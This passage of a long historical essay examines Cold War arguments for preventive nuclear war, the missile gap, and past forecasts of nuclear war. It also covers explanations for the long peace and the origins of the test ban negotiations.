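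The policy therefore depended on a guess about Stalin, which Russell later changed. In *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, a letter to an American correspondent, Russell (1948) wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, though he hoped he was wrong. He expected the Red Army to overrun Western Europe, most of its educated people to die in labour camps, and the region to need hundreds of years to recover. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote. But he saw a great advantage in waiting until the West could defend its lines in Germany and Italy, because military strategists had told him that the West would be in a better position in a few years and that Russia would still have no bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb fifteen months after the letter.

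George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containment (patient resistance to Soviet expansion), had already published a strong objection to threats. He thought the Soviet government would often retreat when it met firm resistance, but that public threats could leave it unable to retreat without losing prestige. Blitz thinks Russell's case is weaker because he never answered Kennan, and may not have read him.

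In November 1948 Russell told an audience at Westminster School in London that if Soviet aggression continued there were three possibilities: war before Russia had the bomb, war after, or submission. He ruled out submission and preferred the earlier war. Nigel Lawson, a pupil at the time and later a British chancellor of the exchequer, remembered this as a call for a nuclear attack. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, objected that Lawson had forgotten the condition that Soviet aggression continued. Lawson replied that Russell had expected it to continue. Russell's list left out the possibility that both sides would have the bomb and not fight.

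Russell's later accounts contradict each other. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". After Marseille published the letter in 1954, Russell said he had completely forgotten ever favouring such threats. Asked about preventive war in a 1959 BBC interview, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." In his autobiography he blamed his memory for the denials and described his 1948 position as a threat that Russia would very likely have yielded to, although he had told Marseille the opposite. Perkins finds it hard to believe that Russell had forgotten completely, because the 1953 denial referred readers to a 1951 letter in which Russell admitted having hoped that threats would work. Perkins suspects that Russell really had forgotten the Marseille letter, and then played down its contents to protect his standing in the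 peace movement.

Russell's public proposals threatened the Soviet Union with war but gave it a way to escape attack. Blitz argues that Russell never publicly advocated preventive war, only a conditional threat meant to avoid one. But Russell told the BBC that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called", so his policy included a preventive war if the threat failed.

### Von Neumann's remark

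The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the atomic bomb and founded game theory, reportedly favored attacking without an ultimatum. He is supposed to have answered any proposal to bomb the Russians tomorrow by asking why not today, and any proposal to do it at five o'clock with "why not one o'clock?"

The quotation attributed to von Neumann comes from his obituary in *Life* magazine, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957). The obituary dates the remark to 1950 but names no one who heard it, and von Neumann was no longer alive to confirm it. Later books took the quotation from Blair, sometimes through one another. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* even says that *Life* printed it in 1950, which would have given von Neumann seven years to correct it.

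Von Neumann probably favoured preventive war, though his exact words about one o'clock are much less certain. Blair describes him as one of the few scientists who supported such a war, and reports that after 1945 he wanted the United States to build more powerful bombs and use them before the Soviet Union had any. According to Blair, he reasoned that world government was inevitable but could never come while Soviet communism ruled half the world. He also said of the Russians that war was a question of "when", not "whether".

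Blair does not use game theory to explain this opinion as the reasoning of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Zagare (2018) argues in *Explaining the Long Peace* that one account that does attributes to von Neumann a view of the Cold War that has no basis in fact.

### Why Truman and Eisenhower refused

In April 1950 Truman's advisers considered preventive war in NSC-68, the secret paper that became the basis of American Cold War strategy. They called it "generally unacceptable to Americans" and warned that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". They expected many people, especially in Western Europe, to doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a decent international order afterwards. Victory, they concluded, would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict with communism.

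They also opposed going to war now on military grounds, because they did not expect an atomic attack to make the Soviet Union surrender and thought its army could still take most of Europe and Asia. The war would therefore bring far greater losses than its supporters supposed, and might not prevent a later one. They did allow for striking first if a Soviet attack was already on its way.

Truman rejected the idea in public too. In August 1950 his navy secretary, Francis Matthews, proposed starting a war to "compel cooperation for peace". A week later Truman told the country in a broadcast that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

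Dwight Eisenhower took the argument for preventive war seriously before he rejected it. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of an endless arms race. He thought that if the cost became too great, the United States might have to consider whether "our duty to future generations" required it to start a war at the best moment. In August 1954 he told reporters that preventive war had become impossible because it would leave several cities in ruins. His basic national security policy of January 1955, NSC 5501, stated that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war".

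The private letter makes Eisenhower's later refusal more convincing, because it shows that he was not simply repeating a conventional moral view. Attacking had also become riskier, and fear of what a nuclear war would do had become a reason not to start one. In 1946 the Soviet Union could not have bombed an American city with atomic weapons, but by 1954 it had some chance of doing so.

### The missile gap

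In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. This belief in a "missile gap" led to what the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* calls a "mistaken sprint", a rush to build weapons against a lead that the rival does not have. The response to the supposed German bomb was an earlier case. So was the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American analysts forecast hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers. The United States enlarged its own bomber force in response, but the Soviet Union built only 93 of the type that worried the analysts most.

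The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In November a committee of outside experts gave Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Without those bombers, the United States could not retaliate, and the Soviet Union could attack or blackmail it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

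Daniel Ellsberg, who first worked at RAND in the summer of 1958, recalled in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he worked seventy-hour weeks on the danger of a surprise attack, and that he and his colleagues believed they were literally saving the world. He and another young analyst, Alain Enthoven, did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect from it. By his account, the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. The Army and Navy's much lower forecasts had little influence. The Air Force, which would run most of the American missiles, had an obvious interest in high numbers, but the other services had just as obvious an interest in low ones.

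Declassified National Intelligence Estimates, the joint forecasts of the American intelligence agencies, show how far the numbers fell.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 now, with little increase in the coming months |

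Satellite photographs settled whether the Soviet Union had a large hidden missile force. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a Corona satellite, which photographed the Soviet Union from orbit and dropped the film in a capsule. The early Soviet missile was too large to move except by rail, so analysts could search along the railway lines. By September 1961 they had photographs of enough of the country to rule out such a force.

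Ellsberg gives a lower figure than the estimate, recalling that the Soviet Union had "exactly four" missiles, all at Plesetsk in the north, against about forty American ones. The estimate may have allowed for launchers that the satellites had missed, but the United States was ahead on either figure.

By then the United States had ordered many missiles. Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap but still approved the Atlas, the Titan, the submarine-launched Polaris, and the Minuteman, which could be kept ready to fire in an underground silo. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In March 1961, six months before the September estimate, he asked Congress for money to build Polaris submarines faster and double Minuteman production capacity. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 41 Polaris submarines.

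The *Bulletin* article is partly right to blame the sprint for hastening the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. But fear of a missile gap cannot explain why the United States wanted such missiles, because von Neumann's study groups had set the direction of the American long-range missile programme in 1954, three years before Sputnik. It better explains the hurry and, in part, how many missiles were built. Kennedy's government kept expanding the Minuteman force after it knew that there was no gap, which suggests that Congress, the Air Force and the wish to stay ahead would have produced a large force anyway. Some of the new weapons also made a surprise attack less tempting, because they were carried by submarines that the Soviet Union could not easily find.

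The experts' mistake was understandable, because not building looked so dangerous. If an unnecessary missile programme does 5 units of harm and facing a real gap without one does 100, a government should build whenever the chance of a gap is above 5%. The case for preventive war is similar, but a government that builds, unlike one that attacks, can still change its mind when better evidence arrives. This calculation leaves out the rival's response. If the build-up itself adds three percentage points to the risk of suffering the 100 units of harm, the expected harm from building rises to 8, and the chance of a gap has to be above 8% to justify it.

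The new figure mattered to Ellsberg mainly for what it implied about Soviet aims. Between 1959 and 1962 the Soviet Union had its only chance to build enough missiles for a disarming first strike, and it had not tried. He concluded that the idea behind his work, that the Soviet Union was bent on world conquest as Hitler had been, had collapsed. This conclusion goes somewhat too far, because the first Soviet missile was clumsy and took hours to prepare, so even an aggressive government had reason to wait for a better one. The September 1961 estimate also included 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. But the Soviet Union had plainly not made the all-out effort that American forecasters had assumed.

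### Why fear made some people cautious and others aggressive

Nearly everyone in these disputes feared a nuclear war. They differed over whether the rival would bargain and whether a later war was avoidable.

| | Would the rival bargain? | Was a later war avoidable? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein, 1947 | Perhaps in time | Yes, through world government | Invite the Soviet Union to join, and start without it if it refused |
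| Kennan, 1947 | Yes, if it could retreat without losing prestige | Yes | Contain it patiently |
| Drafters of NSC-68, 1950 | Not until the West was stronger | Yes | Build up quickly, but do not attack |
| Russell, December 1947 | Yes, under threat of war | Only through world government | Issue an ultimatum |
| Russell, May 1948 | No | Only through world government | Fight, preferably once Western Europe could be defended |
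| Von Neumann, as Blair describes him | No | No | Attack at once |

Einstein and Russell are the most useful comparison because they agreed on so much. Both were socialists who disliked the Soviet dictatorship, accepted that some wars were justified, and thought only a world government could prevent nuclear war. Blitz traces their disagreement partly to their views of the Soviet Union. Russell saw it as another Nazi Germany that would treat every concession as weakness, while Einstein thought more about the Soviet people, who had lost millions of lives to the Nazis. Einstein could therefore leave the Soviets an open invitation to join a world government, while Russell felt he had to force an answer before Stalin had the bomb.

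NSC-68 shared much of Russell's distrust but argued that the West could still avoid war by becoming stronger. It called for a buildup because it had given up on an early bargain, and Truman had approved the hydrogen bomb for the same reason. People who wanted to attack had usually given up on lasting peace as well. However, believing that an outcome is inevitable does not always make people hurry. Kennan thought Soviet leaders could be patient because they were sure communism would win in the end. Moltke was in a hurry because he expected a war and thought Germany's chances in it were getting worse.

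Moral limits also mattered. In September 1945 Russell wrote to a friend that the world could be saved only if America went to war with Russia within two years and built a world empire on the atomic bomb, but that he "should not dream of advocating" this. Within weeks he publicly proposed an ultimatum, which let him pursue much the same end while hoping to avoid war.

He gave up the ultimatum after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. As late as 1950 he still thought war preferable to Soviet rule of the world, so his opinion of Stalin had hardly softened. But he could no longer expect a short war in which only one side had atomic bombs.

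## What did Cold War forecasters predict, and why has it not happened?

Once the Soviet Union could strike back, few people still wanted to attack it to prevent a later nuclear war, but many continued to expect one. Some gave dates or probabilities, so we can check their predictions.

### Snow's certainty

In his 1960 address, Snow described the choice between agreed limits on nuclear arms and a continued arms race as an "either-or". He admitted that limits carried some risk, because the United States could not get the near-perfect security it was asking for. But he called the consequences of having no limits "not a risk but a certainty". The Soviet–American race would speed up, and other countries would join it. Within six years at most, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs, and within ten years at most, "some of those bombs are going off."

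Snow thought that a dozen or more states could build bombs in about six years, because plutonium was fairly easy to make. He argued statistically that if enough states made enough weapons, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. That is true over a long enough period if the yearly risk never falls towards zero, but it does not establish when one would explode. A 99% chance of an explosion within ten years requires a risk of about 37% every year, and Snow gave no evidence for a risk that high.

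Events followed neither of Snow's two paths. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water, but continued testing underground. The number of American and Soviet warheads nearly doubled between 1960 and 1970. Snow had expected China and several other states to get the bomb. China tested one in 1964, but the others did not. When American bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the ordinary explosives in some of their hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

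I would not accept the defence that the partial ban met Snow's condition, because he had described a test ban as only a token beginning, and the growth in weapons that he blamed for the danger continued.

Snow had been much more hopeful six years earlier. In *Reflections on Mr. Dean's Report*, a magazine article of March 1954, he guessed that an uneasy peace based on mutual fear was "much more likely than not". He pointed out that the Soviet Union did not need to match the American stockpile, since about a thousand bombs could destroy the major towns of America and England. Winston Churchill likewise suggested to Parliament a year later that safety might become "the sturdy child of terror". Snow may have changed his mind because he was writing about two hostile camps in 1954 but was worried about a dozen or more nuclear states by 1960, though he did not explain the change in the address.

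### The RAND panel of 1963–64

RAND produced a more careful forecast. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) collected predictions from 82 people, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. The others included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The participants worked in six panels, one on preventing war. They used what RAND called the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire alone, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The experts never meet, so a famous or persuasive member has less influence over the rest.

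The war panel answered four questionnaires between June 1963 and January 1964, with 18, 12, 13 and 17 replies. Its median estimate of the chance of another major war within ten years was 10% at both the start and the end. Its median estimate for a war within 25 years fell over the same period, to 20% according to the body of Gordon and Helmer's report and 25% according to the summary. More than half of the panel's members answered only one questionnaire, so changes in who replied could explain some of the fall. However, nobody who answered both the first questionnaire, before the partial test ban, and the last, after it, raised their estimate of the risk.

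The panel also estimated how a major war would begin if one did:

- a political crisis that escalated: 45%
- a small war that escalated: 37%
- inadvertence: 11%
- a surprise attack outside any crisis: 7%

Only five years earlier, surprise attack had been the danger that preoccupied Ellsberg and his RAND colleagues.

Members proposed 42 ways to make war less likely. Those they ranked highest were larger Western conventional forces, better protection for command systems and retaliatory weapons, and weapons on both sides that could survive an attack but were useless for launching a surprise one. They ranked unilateral American steps towards disarmament last. One respondent strongly opposed moving towards a world government, the remedy that Einstein and Russell had favoured. The respondent argued that people throughout history had escaped from oppressive states to freer ones, and that a single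 world state would leave them nowhere to go.

Gordon and Helmer then asked how much the risk would fall if governments vigorously pursued the measures each respondent favoured. The panel's median estimate of the risk fell by 75% for the ten-year period and 70% for the 25-year period. These figures overstate how much most members expected the measures to help. When Gordon and Helmer compared each person's estimates with and without the measures, the typical reduction was only 25% for ten years and 33% for 25 years.

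No major war between the great powers had broken out by 1974 or by 1989. An event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen, so this is consistent with the panel's forecasts but does not prove them right. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The panel scores 0.01 for its ten-year forecast and 0.04 for its 25-year forecast, while Snow, who claimed certainty, scores 1, the worst possible. Someone who had called war impossible would have scored a perfect 0, so a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

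The other panels had a mixed record. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND retrospective, Bauman (2020) credits them with foreseeing artificial organs and automatic translation. But they expected the world population to reach 8 billion in 2100, and it had already reached 7.8 billion by 2020. Bauman does not discuss the war forecasts.

### How many countries would have the bomb?

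By early 1963 four countries had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful". He said a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25.

China had nuclear weapons by 1970, and Israel almost certainly did too, though it has never acknowledged them. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. That brought the total to seven by 1975, fewer than half of Kennedy's lower figure. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists nine today, after the addition of Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa also built six bombs but later dismantled them.

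Kennedy was defending his test ban talks, so he had a reason to stress the danger. His forecast was a conditional warning, as his "unless" shows, and he got a partial test ban that August. But the ban alone is unlikely to explain why the forecast did not come true, because France and China refused to sign it and South Africa later built its bombs without a confirmed test.

Both Snow and Kennedy seem to have assumed that most countries able to build a nuclear bomb would do so. By the 1960s many countries had the necessary materials and trained people, or could have got them. Most decided not to build one, some because the United States had promised to protect them and others because a bomb was expensive and likely to alarm their neighbours. A treaty against the spread of the bomb to new states followed in 1968, and its effect is still disputed.

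### Later polls and surveys

Expectations of war rose again around 1980. In *Four Minutes to Midnight*, a lecture broadcast by the BBC, Humphrey (1981) cited polls in which nearly half of British adults expected a nuclear war in their lifetime. Fewer than one in ten thought that they and their families would survive it. The forecast could still come true for the younger adults of that time. Someone who was 18 would now be 63, and someone who was 40 would be 85.

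Humphrey, a Cambridge psychologist, also quoted President Jimmy Carter's farewell address as saying that it was "now only a matter of time" before someone let the weapons loose. Carter had said that it "may only be a matter of time" as arsenals grew and more governments acquired the bomb. Humphrey's version left out the "may" and the reasons, so Carter's warning read as a prediction.

The most thorough recent survey found much lower odds. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster said 1%, and a sample of the American public said 10%. The experts and superforecasters typically spent nine hours on two questionnaires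 and wrote thousands of words explaining their forecasts.

According to a later summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, respondents thought a crisis communication system linking several countries would reduce the risk most. They expected less from two better-known proposals, a promise never to use nuclear weapons first and an end to the American president's sole power to order their use. This fits the RAND panel's belief that a war would probably grow out of a crisis.

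In three workshops, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely escalation would be in specific hypothetical crises. It did so partly to find out why they disagreed, which a single figure for the next twenty years cannot show.

Other surveys produced more alarming figures, but they asked different questions. In *Expert Survey of Conflict Risk between the Russian Federation and any EU state*, Bormann (2025) asked 210 academics at German universities how likely war was between Russia and a member of the European Union within five years. The question was not about nuclear weapons. The median answer was 15%, and the average was 26% because some respondents gave very high figures.

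*Global war fears rising among security experts*, a news report, describes an Atlantic Council survey in which 40.5% of experts expected a world war by 2035. That figure is the share of experts who thought war was likely, not the probability they gave it. The share would rise from zero to 100% if every expert's estimate of the chance of war went from 45% to 55%.

### Did people act as if they believed it?

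A person can predict disaster for effect, so how people lived is useful evidence of what they believed. Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1975 lecture that soon after the war he sat in a New York restaurant and worked out how far the damage from a Hiroshima bomb would reach. When he saw people building a bridge, he thought they were crazy, because it would all be destroyed. He told his audience that he had been wrong for thirty years and was glad the builders had gone ahead. He described a strong feeling, but did not say he had given anything up because of it.

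Ellsberg, who died in 2023 at the age of 92, stayed out of RAND's pension scheme. This is better evidence, since it cost him money. But he told the story in a memoir almost sixty years later, and many people in their twenties neglect their pensions without expecting a nuclear war.

The economist Joel Slemrod looked for the same behaviour in whole populations. If people expect to die in a war, they have less reason to save. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) he found that Americans saved less when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had set its clock closer to midnight. He later compared about twenty rich countries in the early 1980s. Private saving as a share of income was about four percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten percentage points higher.

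That effect is suspiciously large. Countries differ in taxes, pensions and other things that affect saving, and twenty countries are too few to separate these causes. The clock also reflects the opinion of the *Bulletin*'s editors, which savers may not have shared. Slemrod's results are consistent with sincere fear, but they are fairly weak evidence that fear changed how people lived.

Humphrey's figures suggest that many frightened people did not act on their fear. In one British survey, 70% said they were worried about nuclear weapons, but nine out of ten of these said either that nothing could be done or that they were unwilling to do anything. The rest mentioned actions such as going on a march or writing to a newspaper. Humphrey blamed several causes, including the difficulty of imagining deaths on such a scale, embarrassment at raising the subject, and helplessness. Some people who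 told a pollster they expected a war may also not have believed it very firmly.

### What 81 years without a nuclear war can rule out

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk were the same every year, and we call it r, the chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war would be

(1 − r)⁸¹.

If the risk of nuclear war were a steady 1% a year, the chance of going 81 years without one would be 44%. At 3% a year the chance would be 8%, and at 10% it would be 0.02%. The absence of nuclear war so far therefore almost rules out a steady risk of 10% and makes 3% look unlikely. A risk of 1% is quite consistent with the record, but it would still mean a 56% chance of nuclear war in the next 81 years.

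The same formula makes it possible to compare forecasts that cover different periods.

| Forecast | Yearly risk it implies | Chance of 81 years without the event |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, 1960, taking "certainty" as 99% within ten years | 37% | Practically zero |
| RAND panel, 1964: 10% in ten years | About 1% | 43% |
| RAND panel, 1964: 20% in 25 years | 0.9% | 49% |
| American public, 2024: 10% before 2045 | 0.5% | 65% |
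| Experts, 2024: 5% before 2045 | 0.3% | 81% |
| Superforecasters, 2024: 1% before 2045 | 0.05% | 96% |

The forecasts concern different events. Snow meant any bomb going off, the RAND panel meant a major war, and Williams and colleagues asked about 10 million deaths. Still, only Snow's forecast clearly conflicts with the record. The others differ by a factor of about twenty, and 81 years is too short to choose between them.

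Suppose someone in 1945 thought yearly risks of 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 10% were equally likely. After 81 years of peace, that person should give them probabilities of about 64%, 31%, 6% and almost zero. The peace is good evidence against the most frightening estimates, but it is still consistent with a serious danger.

The real risk was not the same every year. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that the odds of war had seemed to him "between one out of three and even". If the risk was one in three in 1962 and 0.5% in every other year, the chance of reaching 2026 without a war was still about 45%. The record therefore rules out a high average risk, but not a few extremely dangerous weeks.

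### The objection that only survivors can look back

If any nuclear war would kill everyone, people looking back would always find that no such war had happened, whether the risk was 0.1% or 10%, so we could not estimate the risk from the absence of one. Writers on human extinction call this effect the "anthropic shadow".

The objection is right about a war that leaves no survivors, but few forecasters expected one. Einstein thought that about a third of humanity would live. Using his figure, we can correct for the deaths by weighting each possible history by the number of people left to look back on it. If the yearly risk of war was 1%, someone looking back would have a 70% chance of seeing an unbroken peace, compared with 44% without the correction. If the risk was 3%, the chance would be 22% instead of 8%. Peace is still more likely under the lower risk, but about three times as likely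 instead of five. Philosophers disagree about whether the correction is legitimate.

Survivorship bias barely affects the evidence on smaller nuclear events. A single nuclear bomb dropped on an army in Korea or Vietnam, or an accidental nuclear explosion at an air base, would have left nearly everyone alive to record it. No such event has happened either, and survivorship bias cannot explain why.

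### Why the war did not come

An explanation has to account for why nuclear-armed states did not use their bombs on each other or on countries that had none, and why no weapon exploded by accident. The usual explanations cover different parts of this.

Brodie's theory of deterrence predicts that a government will not launch a nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate, and that nuclear-armed rivals will keep their conflicts small. The superpowers behaved this way for more than forty years, sometimes in circumstances where earlier great powers would probably have gone to war.

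The hardest fact to explain by deterrence is that nuclear states also held back when they had little reason to fear retaliation. The United States lost the war in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none. North Vietnam's allies, the Soviet Union and China, had them, but probably neither would have risked its own cities by retaliating. Nuclear weapons have also failed to prevent some attacks on states that had them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

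In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that, according to SIPRI, probably had nuclear roles. SIPRI's director thinks the outbreak of this conflict challenges the logic of deterrence. But both sides took steps to avoid escalation, as deterrence theory predicts once fighting has begun. The conflict is better evidence that deterrence allows very dangerous fighting than that it fails. Deterrence also depends on leaders understanding what will happen to them if they attack, and SIPRI researcher Matt Korda says authoritarian leaders may not get accurate information in a crisis.

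The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders came to see using nuclear weapons as wrong, not just risky. If so, they should hold back even against enemies who cannot retaliate, as the United States did in Vietnam. Leaders who want to use the bomb should also see its reputation as an obstacle. In March 1953, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, which suggests that they did not feel free to use them.

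Survey experiments are the best evidence against a strong nuclear taboo. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which an invasion would kill about 20,000 Americans. Nearly 60% said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city instead, even one that killed two million civilians. Survey respondents bear no responsibility for the result, and presidents may feel the taboo more strongly than voters. But a president who wanted to use the bomb might meet less public resistance than Tannenwald's theory suggests, and a taboo cannot prevent accidents.

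Benoît Pelopidas, a French scholar of nuclear history, argued in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that some crises ended safely through luck, for reasons nobody controlled. He thinks historians who credit good management encourage governments to be overconfident. If he is right, newly opened records should keep revealing dangers that leaders did not know about, and they have. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American navy dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. In January 1961, a bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

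Luck is hard to accept as the whole explanation because it would have had to hold every time. If there were ten incidents, each with a 30% chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, the chance of escaping all ten would be only 3%. It is more likely that most of the incidents were less dangerous than they look, often because some other safeguard would have stopped them. Nobody can say how much less dangerous they were, because a switch that worked once may have been very reliable or may have been unreliable and happened to work. Luck is still the most plausible explanation for a few of the worst moments, and one or two lucky escapes are compatible with a low average risk.

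**Exaggerated danger.** The political scientist John Mueller argued in *Atomic Obsession* (2009) that nuclear weapons had little to do with the long peace, because the great powers had just fought the Second World War and did not want another. Mueller also thinks that the weapons have few military uses, which would explain why nobody has used them since 1945 and why so few countries built them. He was right about proliferation, which Snow and Kennedy got badly wrong.

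He is less convincing about war. The horror of the First World War did not prevent a second one 21 years later. In 2022 Russia started the largest war in Europe since 1945 by invading Ukraine, which had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally bound to defend it, so memories of 1945 are not enough to stop a major power from trying to conquer a neighbour. Kennedy and Khrushchev were also afraid of nuclear war in 1962, and their fear seems to have made them more willing to compromise, even if they overestimated the danger.

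**Warnings that prevented what they predicted.** A forecast of war may frighten governments into making war less likely. One member of a RAND panel objected to the whole exercise on these grounds, since a prediction that changes the outcome might seem impossible to get right. Gordon and Helmer showed that such a prediction can be accurate. Suppose the chance of war is 20% if forecasters say nothing, and falls by one percentage point for every two they announce. Announcing 20% would lower the chance to 10% and make the forecast wrong, but announcing 13.3% would lower it to 13.3% and make the forecast right. A forecaster can therefore allow for the effect of a warning and still give an honest figure, without calling the disaster certain in order to be heard.

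If warnings explain the peace, governments should have changed their weapons or procedures soon after hearing them, and for the reasons given. This happened at least once. In 1958 the RAND analyst Fred Iklé and two colleagues studied how a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or without permission. They recommended locks on the weapons and better screening of the people who handled them. Members of Congress who toured European bases in 1960 were alarmed at how thinly some American bombs were guarded. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO.

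The best evidence against this explanation is that governments often did the opposite of what forecasters urged. Snow wanted fewer weapons, but the superpowers kept adding to their stockpiles until the mid-1980s, when they had more than 60,000 warheads between them, and they still did not go to war with each other. Iklé had more success with a narrower warning, perhaps because he described a fault that engineers could fix without Soviet cooperation.

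## Did fear of nuclear war produce the arms control agreements?

Kennedy could order coded locks for American weapons on his own, but he needed Soviet consent to limit nuclear tests, and his successors needed it to limit missiles. The two governments reached a series of arms control agreements between 1963 and 1987. Fear of nuclear war contributed to nearly all of them. Usually both governments also had something else to gain and left themselves free to keep improving their weapons.

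### The manifesto and the Pugwash meetings

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, who had wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war seven years earlier, read reporters in London a warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Einstein had signed the warning, Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), shortly before he died, and Rotblat was among the nine other signers. They were careful not to sound too certain, and reported that none of the experts "will say that the worst results are certain".

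The Russell-Einstein Manifesto proposed giving up war itself. It predicted that any ban on hydrogen bombs would collapse once a war began, because both sides would start making them. But it still welcomed a ban as a first step, since it would reduce the fear of surprise attack.

The appeal gave scientists from both sides a place to meet, though governments did not give up war. Pugwash's *London launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) describes how the appeal led to a 1957 conference in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two people attended, three of them from the Soviet Union. More conferences followed, with Rotblat as the main organiser. Many participants also advised their governments, so an argument made in private at Pugwash could reach officials who would have ignored a public appeal.

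### Fear of war and fear of fallout

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Bravo released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice what the bomb's designers expected. Radioactive dust, known as fallout, fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto cited fallout as a reason to think that a nuclear war could kill everyone. Many other people worried more that the tests were already poisoning their food.

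The two fears called for different remedies. Moving the tests underground would stop most of the fallout without making war any less likely.

The American records in Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) help separate the motives for the treaty. The Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, while its own studies raised doubts about radioactive strontium in food. A government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, but the science was much less settled in the 1950s. Higuchi argues in *Political Fallout* that fallout became unacceptable through a worldwide political struggle over what the uncertain evidence meant and how much risk people should have to bear.

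President Eisenhower worried about his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in May 1954. The pressure on the United States to stop nuclear testing grew in March 1958, when the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its own tests.

That August, Eisenhower told Lewis Strauss, who had just left the chairmanship of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the commission's case for more testing "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". Strauss recorded the conversation himself and strongly opposed stopping the tests, so his record is excellent evidence that dread of an endless race influenced the decision to stop. But Eisenhower also had another reason, which was that a halt would help to preserve an American lead. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had told the government that by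 the end of 1958 the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon.

### The Geneva experts and the moratorium

Eisenhower first wanted to know whether cheating on a test ban could be detected, and in the summer of 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to find out. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for the CIA, describes how they bargained over the number of monitoring stations. To identify explosions as small as one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) anywhere in the world, the Western experts wanted about 650 stations and the Soviets proposed 100. The two sides then agreed to try to identify only explosions of five kilotons or more, and the Soviets accepted the Western figure of 160 to 170 stations.

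The Soviet delegates also accepted flights to collect radioactive dust, with foreign observers on board, after weeks of apparently waiting for instructions. Scoville took these concessions as proof that Moscow wanted an agreement. The concessions also suggest that the scientists could persuade each other only as far as their governments allowed.

Underground tests were the main difficulty because their vibrations resemble those of earthquakes. The experts thought the stations might be unable to identify as many as 100 suspicious events a year, and that these would need on-site inspection.

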